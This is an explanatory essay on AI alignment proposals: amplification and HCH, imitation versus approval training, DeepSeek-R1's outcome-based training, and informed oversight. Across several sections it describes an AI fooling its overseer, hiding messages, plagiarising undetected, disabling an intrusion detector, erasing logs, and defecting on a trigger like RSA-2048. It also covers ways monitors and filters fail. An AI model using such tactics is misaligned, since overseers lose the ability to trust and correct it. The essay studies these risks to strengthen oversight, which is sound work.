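No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but the test still matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimize hard for it. A loss function that works with today's models may fail when training gets stronger. If developers know that a model with the lowest possible loss would be safe, they can rule out a failure at that extreme. A model could still go wrong before reaching it, for example by deceiving its overseer.

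The end point of training by imitation is HCH, the tree of people. Hubinger argues that training on approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with approval-seeking models, because the person who rates each answer consults a model that also learned to win approval. This differs from the result one might expect, a model that gives the answers HCH would rate highest. He considers the alternating tree unsafe because he thinks people's approval is easy to game.

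Developers could ask the person to write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it. Hubinger doubts this would help, since reading the model's answer may still change how the person thinks about the rating.

One commenter objected that no loss function that depends only on a model's answers can pass the test, because for every perfect imitator there is another model that gives the same answers but first hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects anything as part of its output.

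### What the people in the tree may not do

The argument also needs HCH to be safe, which Yudkowsky's example of the uncomprehending bureaucracy calls into question. Hubinger's answer is to instruct the people in HCH not to run arbitrary Turing machines, meaning they shouldn't blindly follow the steps of any program. He thinks there is a strong case that a large group of people with that instruction would be aligned.

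A commenter pointed out that a low-bandwidth overseer may be able to do complex work only by following such a program. Hubinger agreed, but said this was a reason to think HCH would be uncompetitive, not unaligned. The commenter replied that alignment is then trivial, since developers could tell everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger granted the point and restated his claim that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe.

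The instruction has to rule out more than blind program-following, because imitation can also bring search back in. William_S (2019) shows how in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. A person in the tree can sample possible answers, ask the amplified overseer to score each one, and keep the highest-scoring answer. A model that imitates this person learns to give that answer. Reinforcement learning instead makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its score. With perfect training and unlimited computation, both methods arrive at the highest-scoring answer, even if it scores well only because it fools the overseer.

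Wei Dai and another commenter, Rohin Shah, objected that this isn't what people normally mean by imitation. They argued that if the overseer searches only a little, for safety, a faithful copy should do the same. William_S replied that the people in the tree can run an unlimited search by default. Developers could tell them to search less, but somebody would first have to work out what a safe limited search is, and the system would have to stay capable.

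In the discussion of Hubinger's argument, he also noted that developers can restrict approval-based training, for example by discarding any answer outside a fixed library of sentences or by using a sceptical judge who rejects any answer the judge doesn't understand. So the safety of either method depends heavily on its restrictions, and tighter restrictions are likely to make the system less capable.

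### Tasks that imitation may not reach

William_S thinks imitation is probably safer for problems that people can solve by splitting them up without any search, and he would use it as much as possible. But he worries that many problems aren't like this, including the problem of finding better ways to split problems up. Suppose the people in the tree always attack a certain kind of proof by listing cases, while a much shorter proof starts from a lemma that none of them would think to try. A model that imitates them will list cases too. To find the lemma, the system would have to try many ways of starting and keep those that lead to highly rated proofs, which is a search for whatever gets approval.

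His 2019 post presents this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, because the system could learn to split problems better than the people who first taught it. But he adds that a long series of such updates could make it behave very differently from anything those people demonstrated.

According to one participant's summary, Christiano also thinks the amplified overseer may become too capable for the model to copy, and the closest copy the model can manage may not be a good one. Another forum comment gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a glass, which may almost reproduce an expert's movements and still fail. A reward for lifting the glass would penalize the errors that matter, whereas a simple measure of distance from the expert's movements treats a harmless wobble and a missed grip much the same. One suggested remedy is for the overseer to simplify its answers, as a teacher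 does for a child, and return to simpler ones whenever the model stops learning.

Hubinger gives several replies to the objection that imitation is uncompetitive. Copying what people write is a language-modelling problem, so imitation benefits from general progress on language models. Developers can give more weight to the most important examples. He also thinks it is acceptable for a safe method to need more resources by a constant factor. He expects imitation to do well on tasks such as general decision-making and design, but not on fine motor control.

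### Actions that work for unknown reasons

A milder alternative lets the AI search, but only for actions the overseer can recognize as good. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes such an agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. No other procedure would earn higher ratings from Hugh, but Arthur may still miss the best action because Hugh can't give credit for good consequences he doesn't foresee.

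Christiano illustrated this limit when discussing how an overseer should judge its AI. Suppose an action X leads to good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that approves only of actions it understands would not approve of X. More amplification might eventually reveal why X works, but by then the AI would be capable enough to find a more sophisticated action Y that works for reasons even the improved overseer can't understand. The overseer would therefore continue to lag behind the AI even as it learned more.

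Someone in the discussion asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action, such as the staff's restarting the server on Tuesday nights, just because it observes that the action works. Christiano agreed that a competitive system would need this kind of reasoning, but relying on it brings back the danger that the approval rule was meant to prevent. The questioner gave the example of someone who tries many ways of protecting a network and happens on one that makes a faulty detector report no attack while an attack is under way. The method's record looks excellent, so the person uses it more. The Tuesday restart might appear to work for a similar reason if it erases the logs that would have shown a break-in.

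Christiano described the same choice on a larger scale in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse and accept "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Refusing one accelerator may sacrifice little, but always refusing would exclude every design whose justification the overseer can't follow, and a more capable AI would probably propose more of those.

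Whether people can keep to such a rule depends on what everyone else does. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, but then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people would still want to get richer quickly. In a later forum exchange, an advocate of imitation proposed that governments outlaw advanced reinforcement learning and use large numbers of imitators to enforce the ban. A critic replied that a single country that broke the agreement might become the world's leading economic power within ten years.

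### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented example of what outcome-based training can add is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) was published as a technical report in January 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* that September. Stronger models have since been released, but the paper describes the model's training in unusual detail.

DeepSeek began with a model that had learned to predict text and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The model, R1-Zero, wrote a group of solutions to each problem. For mathematics, a program compared only the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format. Nothing judged whether the reasoning was correct. If rᵢ is the reward for solution i, training strengthened or weakened that solution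 according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes sixteen solutions, and the four that reach the right answer earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Each correct solution then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step in a correct solution is rewarded, including any mistakes that happened to cancel out.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems R1-Zero solved in one attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent in the *Nature* version, compared with 71.0 per cent in the January report. A majority vote over many attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek had left out human solutions because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. Imitative amplification, by contrast, relies on those patterns to keep the system safe.

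DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and gave three reasons for setting them aside. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. A learned judge also invites reward hacking, so developers would have to keep retraining the judge. The last two reasons are practical versions of the amplified overseer's problem, which is to judge reasoning reliably and cheaply enough for training.

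The same paper compares imitation with reinforcement learning on a smaller model. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another only to imitate solutions produced with the finished R1, using about 800,000 examples. The scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the small model | Imitation of R1 |
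|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation won every comparison, which suggests it isn't always a weak way to train. But the small model was imitating R1, which had learned from outcomes. An overseer meant to avoid outcome-driven search can't use such a teacher without inheriting whatever the search found. To show that imitation is competitive without that search, developers would need a teacher built only from people's reasoning that performs about as well as R1.

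### Rewarding steps or results

DeepSeek's difficulties with process rewards don't prove that supervising a model's steps must reduce performance. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising the steps with supervising only the final answer on school mathematics. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that emulated it. The paper's best results cut the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning from 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work to 3.4 per cent.

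More recent work suggests that the outcome depends on how developers combine the scores for each step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with a process reward model in two ways. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed almost at once. When they let the worst step determine a solution's value, the models matched outcome-based training in about 30 per cent as many training steps. So process supervision can match outcome-based training in mathematics, at least at this scale. Their best model, however, also used outcome rewards on a tenth of the data, which reduced reward hacking. These experiments used learned judges, and an amplified overseer might judge steps better or might just require more resources. Training on an overseer's approval of each step, without rewarding later results, is a related compromise.

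### New strategies or more reliable old ones

The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent doesn't show how much R1-Zero gained from strategies that people couldn't explain. Its solutions are written in words, and the habits DeepSeek highlights, such as rechecking a step or trying another approach, are familiar to mathematics teachers. The text often mixed languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, which suggests that making the text legible requires only a small sacrifice in performance. Nobody measured what share of the correct solutions depended on ideas a competent reader couldn't follow.

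Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, come closer to separating new abilities from practice. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed many. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has about a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so training could greatly raise its single-attempt score without teaching it anything it couldn't already do.

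Longer training may give a model new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But this doesn't show that people would be unable to understand the solutions.

If most of the gain from outcome-based training comes from practice, an overseer could in principle recover much of it without that training, because the original model already produces the right solution occasionally. But to find that solution, the overseer would have to sample and judge candidates, as Christiano proposed for simulating insight. This is the approval-maximizing search that advocates of imitation only want people to avoid.

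## Informed oversight as the condition for delegating

Sampling many solutions and keeping the best is only as safe as the judgment that picks it. Christiano's condition for relying on that judgment is informed oversight, meaning that the overseer knows everything the supervised system knows about whether its output is good. An overseer who met this condition could use a search or a trained model without following every step, because neither could know of a fault in its output that the overseer had missed.

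He introduced the problem in 2016 with the example of an AI trained to produce original creative work, such as stories, and rewarded according to the overseer's opinion of each one. The AI could copy an obscure book. It needs to have read only that book, while an overseer checking for plagiarism has to search all books. The overseer may therefore praise the copy even if it is a much better critic than the AI.

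In 2019 Christiano returned to the problem, using the example of an AI that defends a computer network. An overseer who watches bits cross an interface learns almost nothing about what the bits do, so even a small gap in the overseer's understanding could hide an attack. The AI in the earlier example, which earns its reward by switching off a detector, exploits such a gap.

The AI gets its extra knowledge from training. The overseer can study the same data, but its explicit reasoning may not extract everything that training encoded in the AI's parameters.

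### How a smarter overseer can know less

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem using a weak agent A and a stronger overseer B. A produces an output y with a true value U(y), and B gives A a reward B(y). This gives A the right incentive if B(y) estimates U(y) as well as A could. B's estimate can be worse than A's even though B is smarter, because A may think of something while choosing y that never occurs to B.

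Suppose A has to fill in a few squares of a Sudoku grid that has many solutions, and its entries are good if at least one solution contains them all. A solves the whole grid but gives B only those squares. B can solve grids too, but most of the solutions it finds will have other numbers in those squares, so it can't tell whether A's entries are good. Similarly, if B wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but can't detect such messages, it has to give the same score to pictures with and without them.

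A comment on the page points out that A can easily justify its Sudoku entries by showing the complete grid. But although someone can prove that a picture contains a hidden message, there is no short proof that it doesn't. Plagiarism and the firewall configuration are similar. One successful attack proves that a configuration is bad, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove that it is good.

Christiano considered asking the agent to explain each action, and rewarding it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. The weakness, as Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose a copied story would get a rating of 9 points if the agent hid the copying, and an informative explanation adds 3. If admitting the copying reduces the rating to 0, an honest agent gets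 3 points in total, while one that stays silent gets 9. Raising the explanation bonus to 20 points would give the honest agent the higher score, but it would also encourage the agent to choose actions that give it a lot to explain.

Another proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, makes up for rare detection with large penalties. If the overseer catches a forbidden action with probability p, it sets the penalty at c/p, so that the agent loses c points on average each time it takes that action. Suppose the agent writes stories, and the overseer checks each one for copying by comparing it with one book picked at random from a catalogue of 10,000. The overseer will catch a copy once in 10,000 times on average, so a penalty of 100,000 points makes the average loss from copying 10 points. If the catalogue really needs 100,000 books to include every possible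 source, the average loss falls to 1 point.

Saunders's scheme assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the concealment. For plagiarism, the catalogue is such a set, but listing everything that might expose an attack on a network is much harder. The agent must also correctly predict a penalty it may never receive in thousands of attempts.

Arbital mentions the more direct remedy of letting B see A's thoughts as well as its output. B would then need to understand how A's thinking works, and the page expresses hope for a solution that requires less knowledge of A's design.

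### Why an informed overseer would be enough

Christiano has a semi-formal argument that an informed overseer would give the agent the right incentives. Let U(a) be the true value of action a, and let the agent's reward be the overseer's expectation of that value:

r(a) = 𝔼ₒ[U(a)].

1. The agent chooses action a₁ over action a₂, so r(a₁) is at least as large as r(a₂).
2. The overseer therefore expects a₁ to be at least as good as a₂.
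3. The developers trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and over their own, so they should expect the same.

The third step fails in the plagiarism example. The overseer may expect the copied story to be worth 9 points and an original one to be worth 6, but developers who learned what the agent knew would no longer trust the score of 9.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses whichever action has the higher reward. This is most doubtful when the agent meets situations unlike those in its training. For example, an agent might have learned to behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find. It would receive full reward throughout training, and even an overseer who knew everything the agent knew might give no warning, because the agent may not know what it will do later.

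For such cases, Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for conditions under which the agent would behave unacceptably. The adversary must describe a condition without producing it, or it would have to factor the number itself. It also needs some way to see how the agent would respond to the description, so this approach depends on understanding the agent's internals too.

The amount of computation the overseer uses also matters. If judging an action takes ten times as much computation as choosing it, judging every action multiplies the total by eleven. Judging one action in a hundred adds only 10 per cent, but then the agent must learn well from occasional rewards.

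### What a computation knows

The condition depends on what it means for a subroutine to know something, particularly if it can't answer questions or might answer them dishonestly. Christiano tried to make this precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He calls the required property ascription universality and describes his definition as preliminary.

The developers find out what the overseer believes by asking it. For a subroutine, the definition considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. One way is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense. Or if a program outputs 1 when given 113327, and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, then in a sense the program knows that 113327 is prime, even if nothing inside it looks like a statement about primes.

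By the same reasoning, a search can know something that none of its parts understands. Suppose a search picks a firewall configuration that triggers a bug in the simulator, and would have picked another if the bug weren't there. Its choice then depends on the bug just as the program's output depends on whether the number is prime. If it is reasonable to say that the search knows about the bug, an informed overseer has to find the bug, even though the search is just a loop that compares scores.

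*Towards formalizing universality* never defines "reasonable" exactly, and calls this the biggest source of informality in its definition. The intended rule is that an ascription of knowledge to a program mustn't supply that knowledge, so a program that answers yes to everything doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

One commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone, and that the same is true of its beliefs. The definition partly avoids this problem by not requiring a single correct answer. Christiano was willing to let people ascribe arbitrary fixed beliefs to an adding machine, even about theology, because such beliefs don't make it harder for an overseer to be better informed than the machine. An overseer has difficulty matching a subroutine only when the subroutine has done work that makes its beliefs accurate.

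### A definition of being better informed

No overseer could satisfy a definition that requires its estimate of every quantity to be more accurate than the subroutine's, because even true information sometimes makes an estimate less accurate. When a medical test gives a false positive, a doctor who learns the result knows more than before but has a worse estimate of whether the patient is ill.

Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of someone deciding whom to trust. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, epistemically dominates another, 𝔼², if

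𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. The symbols have the following meanings.

- 𝔼, without a number, gives the expectations of the people making the decision, such as the developers.
- 𝔼¹ gives the overseer's estimate of every quantity, and 𝔼² gives the estimates that someone has ascribed to the subroutine.
- X is any quantity with fixed limits. For example, it could be 1 if a break-in happens next month and 0 if not.
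- Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of estimates. It must be simple to define and, roughly, depend on only a finite number of them.

The left side is what the developers expect X to be once they know Φ. The right side is what they expect the overseer's estimate of X to be. Suppose they learn from Φ that the overseer's estimate of the chance of a break-in is 2 per cent and the subroutine's is 60 per cent. If the overseer dominates the subroutine, the developers should also say 2 per cent. If the subroutine's estimate moved them to 30 per cent, they would be treating it as a sign that the overseer had missed something.

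This definition awkwardly requires the overseer to know every fact the developers know. If a developer has just thought of a random number, the equality fails for that number. A commenter suggested requiring only that further information about the two sets of estimates add nothing to the overseer's own estimate. Christiano's replacement example, in which two parties know different parts of the answer, shows that this doesn't remove the problem.

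Suppose the overseer knows that one vault is empty and a second holds ten gold bars, but doesn't know which vault the bank is using. It might estimate that the vault in use holds five bars. Developers who know the bank is using the second vault can ask what the overseer believes about that vault, and then correctly expect ten. So the overseer's estimate of the number they care about leaves out information they could get from its other beliefs.

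The definition therefore fits badly with a low-bandwidth overseer, who loses much of what people know. Such an overseer could be universal only from the perspective of someone with similarly limited knowledge. Christiano's example was showing that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well. He thought this would still be fairly reassuring, though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

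The definition also doesn't guarantee that the overseer is right. Developers could satisfy it by trusting an overseer whose arguments are persuasive but invalid. *Towards formalizing universality* defends the definition by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a method that removes the reason for this expectation addresses the original concern. The defence has some force because the developers' trust must survive any suitable information about what the overseer and the subroutine believe, but it doesn't help if the developers reason badly about that information.

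### Idealized and practical universality

No single overseer can be better informed than every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore compares each computation C with an overseer A[C] whose resources depend on C. The family of overseers is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs that A[C] states when asked dominate all the beliefs that anyone can reasonably ascribe to C. Ideally, A[C] needs only slightly more power than C. For example, if C is a tree with a budget of n steps, the aim is for A[C] to need a budget of only kn steps, where k is a constant.

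In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and the overseer may use perfect optimization. The overseer could be a debate in which two perfect debaters argue before a human judge, with more rounds for more complex computations. In the practical version, the overseer also uses C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might train alongside it, share its weights, and refer to individual examples in its data.

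One of the idealized candidates relies on a search. The overseer looks for the most useful advice a for answering a question Q, and a tree of people then answers with the help of that advice:

a* = the a for which Info(a, Q) is largest,
A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*).

The people in the tree compute both Info and Answer, which would let an overseer find the key consideration without working through everything C does. But becoming informed this way already requires an evaluator that can withstand a strong search, because misleading advice might score highest. Christiano expected that the range of inputs people see would have to be restricted, and that even then the scheme might need further security measures.

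He thought none of the practical versions would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism. An overseer may fail because the procedure wouldn't be universal even with perfect optimization, or because optimization is imperfect and the overseer's tools for studying C can't make up for that.

### From linear regression to an alien forecaster

How hard it is to dominate a subroutine depends on how the subroutine works. In most of Christiano's examples, the subroutine searches for a program f that predicts the answers to past questions, then uses f on new questions. The molecular predictor works this way, with the measured molecules as the past questions.

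According to a reply in a later forum discussion, an informed overseer needs to know the facts that the models it trains have learned, but it doesn't have to reverse-engineer them. The easiest case is linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up measured features, each multiplied by a weight. A linear regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting one is much easier than choosing the weights by hand. If the molecular predictor were a linear regression, the overseer could therefore delegate to it and still be informed.

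The Tuesday restart seems to pass for the same reason, since the rule contains no hidden information about why restarting the server works. But informed oversight protects only against a subroutine that has information the overseer lacks. It doesn't help when the subroutine relies on a coincidence that the overseer also mistakes for a real pattern.

#### Deduction

Suppose instead that f draws conclusions from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer who can see the past data can follow f's deductions, check how well the axioms predict that data, and use Bayes' theorem to decide how much to believe the axioms.

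Suppose the overseer initially gives the claim about Bob a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the claim is true, using it should correctly classify 80 per cent of his bets as bluffs or honest, while guessing would get half of them right. After twenty hands with sixteen correct calls, the overseer should give the claim a probability of about 4.5 per cent. After sixty hands with forty-eight correct calls, the probability rises to about 99 per cent. The overseer can then use the claim as an axiom in its own reasoning and reach every conclusion that f reaches.

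#### Physical modelling

The overseer's task gets harder when f simulates the physical world. The overseer can test the simulation against past data in the same way, but it may not be able to interpret the results. For example, f might simulate, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. One could reasonably say that the simulation contains beliefs about Alice and Bob, although it represents only atoms.

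To access those beliefs, the overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which maps patterns of atoms to facts about people. The overseer would have to search for one and check whether it explains things the overseer already knows, such as that Alice was sitting down. Christiano hoped this search wouldn't be much harder than the one that found the simulation, since a simulation that can be used to answer questions about people must already encode part of the mapping.

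#### An alien forecaster

His hardest example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a square grid of numbers, A, where row i and column i both stand for the same statement about the world. The entry A(i, j) is meant to be the chance that statements i and j are both true, so a diagonal entry is the chance that a single statement is true. The program reads its forecast from the corner entry, A(0, 0).

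If statement i is known to be true, the grid entry A(i, j) must equal A(j, j). If statements i and j together imply statement k, A(i, j) can't be larger than A(i, k). The grid must also be positive semidefinite, which means here that no weighted sum of the statements can have a negative average square. Among the grids that satisfy these rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries.

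This isn't how people forecast, but a small case shows why it might work. Take one statement known to be true and two others with chances p and q, and let r be the chance that both are true. The determinant is

p(1 − p)q(1 − q) − (r − pq)².

For any given p and q, it is largest when r = pq, the chance that both statements are true if they are independent. The program therefore treats statements as unrelated unless some rule connects them, which is often sensible.

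Christiano didn't think a universal overseer could depend on finding an argument like this. Finding the argument may be much harder than finding the program. An explanation that people can follow may also be much longer than the program, and many methods that work well may have no neat argument in their favour.

### How to trust something that merely works

The overseer would therefore have to infer from the forecaster's success that its hidden beliefs are also reliable. A Bayesian can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but would find it much harder to work out what the other entries in the grid mean and whether to believe them.

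*Towards formalizing universality* suggests starting from the fact that "this complicated program predicts well" has a low prior probability. A Bayesian would look for an explanation with a higher one. It might find a correspondence between rows of the grid and statements about the world that makes sense of all the rules. It would then compare two explanations. The first is that the program respects known facts about those statements and, separately, happens to forecast well. The second is that the world tends to look like the grid with the largest determinant, which would explain both why the program respects those facts and why it forecasts well.

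The single explanation could have a large advantage. Suppose each claim connecting the grid with the world takes 20 bits to describe, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. An explanation that needs one claim then starts out about a million times more probable than one that needs two. If the Bayesian accepts the single explanation, it can trust the rest of the grid and learn what the forecaster knows.

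Christiano called this discussion speculative and said he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply here. He hoped the simpler explanation would win in exactly those cases where people would believe the grid after careful reflection. There is always the rival hypothesis that a program gives true answers only in the cases the overseer can check. In the later forum discussion, someone worried that an overseer might give this hypothesis a probability of nearly 50 per cent. The reply was that this would probably be catastrophic only if the program was optimizing to push the system off course. That may be true of a molecular predictor, but it is not very reassuring about a trained agent.

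Christiano was less worried about subroutines that design new methods for themselves. If a process f designs a new method g and has good reasons to think g will work, an overseer who knows what f knows will also know those reasons, and so will be better placed to oversee g. He was most worried about methods whose only support is their track record, because the overseer then has no such reasons to draw on.

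### Covering the whole training process

An overseer that examined only the finished model could miss what went into it. Hubinger pointed out that a system might search for ways to betray its users, and that training might then store the results in the weights of a network that works like a lookup table. Nobody would describe a lookup table as believing or searching for anything, so the finished network could pass a test of honesty even though harmful planning had determined its contents. Hubinger concluded that the overseer must be universal with respect to the entire training process.

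Christiano agreed that the table itself is easy to dominate but the process that produced it may not be. He said he meant his examples to cover that process, and they do include the search for f along with f. *Towards formalizing universality* applies the same reasoning to selection. Someone who tries enough computations may find one that happens to trick the overseer, so the overseer must be at least as well informed as the whole selection procedure.

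This requirement is hard to meet for delegated search. A winning firewall configuration is a list of settings, and an overseer could learn everything in it within minutes. But to be informed about the search, the overseer must also learn whatever can be learned about the network and the simulator from the ten thousand comparisons. To meet the condition, it should at least keep the losing candidates and their scores, so that it can see how the winner differed from them.

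### Using the tree to check itself

The tree of people could also contain a harmful process, such as the self-spreading patterns of thought that worried Christiano. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, selection among ideas would be much stronger than the evolution that produced human beings. Christiano proposed Filtered-HCH to detect such processes.

Filtered-HCH answers questions in the same way as HCH, but it checks each computation before it releases the answer. The check works as follows.

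1. The filter receives a transcript of the questions, sub-questions and answers, and treats it as untrusted.
2. It uses Filtered-HCH to find the best argument that something in the transcript is wrong.
3. It asks Filtered-HCH whether, given that argument, it should reject the transcript.
4. It repeats the check three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the transcript, it returns a special symbol instead of an answer.

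If a harmful process has found a way to break the tree, it has, in some sense, information about why the attack would work. A universal filter would have the same information and could block the answer. Voting suits these checks because each one ends in yes or no, whereas several long answers to an open question would be hard to combine.

Suppose any computation of ordinary size has a chance ε = 0.001 of turning harmful, and a check needs k = 10 times the budget. Each check then has a chance of about kε = 0.01 of turning harmful itself. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

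3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

That is less than a third of the original risk. A common shorthand, k²ε², omits the factor of three and gives 0.0001. The benefit depends on checks that take little computation. With k = 30, the vote would fail about 0.26 per cent of the time, more often than an unfiltered computation turns harmful.

It depends even more on the checks failing independently. An argument that corrupts anyone who reads it may corrupt all three checks, in which case repeating them achieves nothing. In the example, checks that always failed together would fail 1 per cent of the time, ten times the original risk. A delegated search might well produce such an argument, since it keeps whatever gets past the evaluator. The hope for these cases is that only a small part of the computation is harmful, and that a filter too small to contain the harmful process can still detect it.

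### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Inaccessible information* (2020), Christiano returned to the problem of information that an AI may have but people can't extract. If a model predicts what Alice will say next, people can wait and check. If they ask what Alice is really thinking, the model may have the answer in its weights, but they can't check what it tells them or be sure that a model that answers checkable questions honestly will answer this one honestly too. He feared that this would favour AIs that seek influence, because they could act on such information while developers had no way to train a helpful AI to share it.

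A year later Christiano pursued the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded. Its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, appeared in December 2021. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the AI may have information that the diamond is gone.

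Developers could train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about what has happened, using examples in which people know the right answer. The reporter might learn to translate the predictor's information into answers, or it might learn to give the answers that a person watching the video would believe. Either reporter would get a perfect score on those examples. Their answers would differ only when the person is mistaken, which is when the developers need a correct answer.

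The report considers using AI assistants to improve people's understanding until they know as much as the predictor, which is close to what amplification is supposed to do. The counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may be a faster way to acquire knowledge than science. It only has to find weights that predict well, while scientists have to find concepts and explain them to each other. People and their assistants might need far more time and computation to understand what the predictor learned than it took to train it. An overseer could stay informed by waiting for them, but would then no longer be competitive.

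The report deliberately looks for the worst case, so the counterexample doesn't show that explanations will fail to keep up with real networks in this way. But an advocate of delegation has to rule that possibility out. In 2019 Christiano hoped that finding a bridging hypothesis would be about as hard as finding the original program, and the counterexample describes a case where it is harder.

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour, published by the AI alignment company Conjecture, Christiano was still describing essentially the same condition, that actions an AI knows people would reject must predictably get low scores. ARC has since turned to mathematical ways of estimating what a trained network will do, and other researchers are building tools for reading a network's internals. As of 2026, nobody has shown that either approach can make an overseer as well informed as an arbitrary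 trained model.

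## Does reinforcement learning as a subroutine differ from distillation?

If nobody can make an overseer as well informed as an arbitrary trained model, ordinary amplification has a problem too, because every round ends by training a model. Distillation uses gradient descent to match the amplified overseer's answers. When the overseer has a model trained to predict bond energies or defend a computer network, that training also uses gradient descent, but for a different objective. Anyone who accepts the distilled assistants in the amplification tree but rejects these task-specific models has to explain why the difference in objective matters so much.

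### The case that they are the same

Amplification is safe only if developers can check a newly trained network and reject it if it is dangerous. They need this check even if they train only by imitation, since a network can reproduce the overseer's answers on every training question and do something else on a new one. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, like the flaws that let specially constructed inputs fool image classifiers. One commenter who was otherwise optimistic about amplification was very worried that learning can produce something other than what developers intended, and thought this probably applied to every approach based on machine learning.

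An advocate of delegation can argue that if the check works on any network, the overseer can apply it to a commissioned model. If no such check exists, amplification fails whether or not the overseer delegates.

This is a good argument about checks that examine the network itself, such as reading its internals or searching for inputs on which it misbehaves. It doesn't cover checks that depend on the training method. Developers can test a distilled assistant by having the amplified overseer work through a sample of questions again and comparing the answers. They can't test a commissioned model this way if the overseer commissioned the model because it couldn't work out the answers itself.

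Dai and Christiano agreed that developers shouldn't have to deal with opaque structures twice, in the tree and again in distillation, but this doesn't settle which of the two should contain them. Commissioned models can't be the only opaque part, because the assistants are networks too. Distillation could be the only opaque part if everyone in the tree reasoned explicitly and only the trained assistant used shortcuts. But a student trained only on the overseer's answers can't learn a regularity in laboratory data that those answers don't reflect. Either someone in the tree has to find the regularity by trial and error, or developers have to train a model on the data. The practical way to avoid duplication is to develop one set of checks for both kinds of model, which requires knowing where the two differ.

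### The signal and the teacher

In distillation by imitation, the overseer decides the right answer before the student responds. A commissioned model instead learns from measurements of the world or of a simulator. These measurements can contain information that nobody in the tree has, which is the reason for using them, but they record only what the instrument detects.

The boundary between reinforcement learning and distillation isn't sharp. Christiano points out that developers can show the overseer any data they might have used for training, including the short-term results of an action, before it rates the action. An overseer who rates an action highly just because it worked is passing on feedback from the environment.

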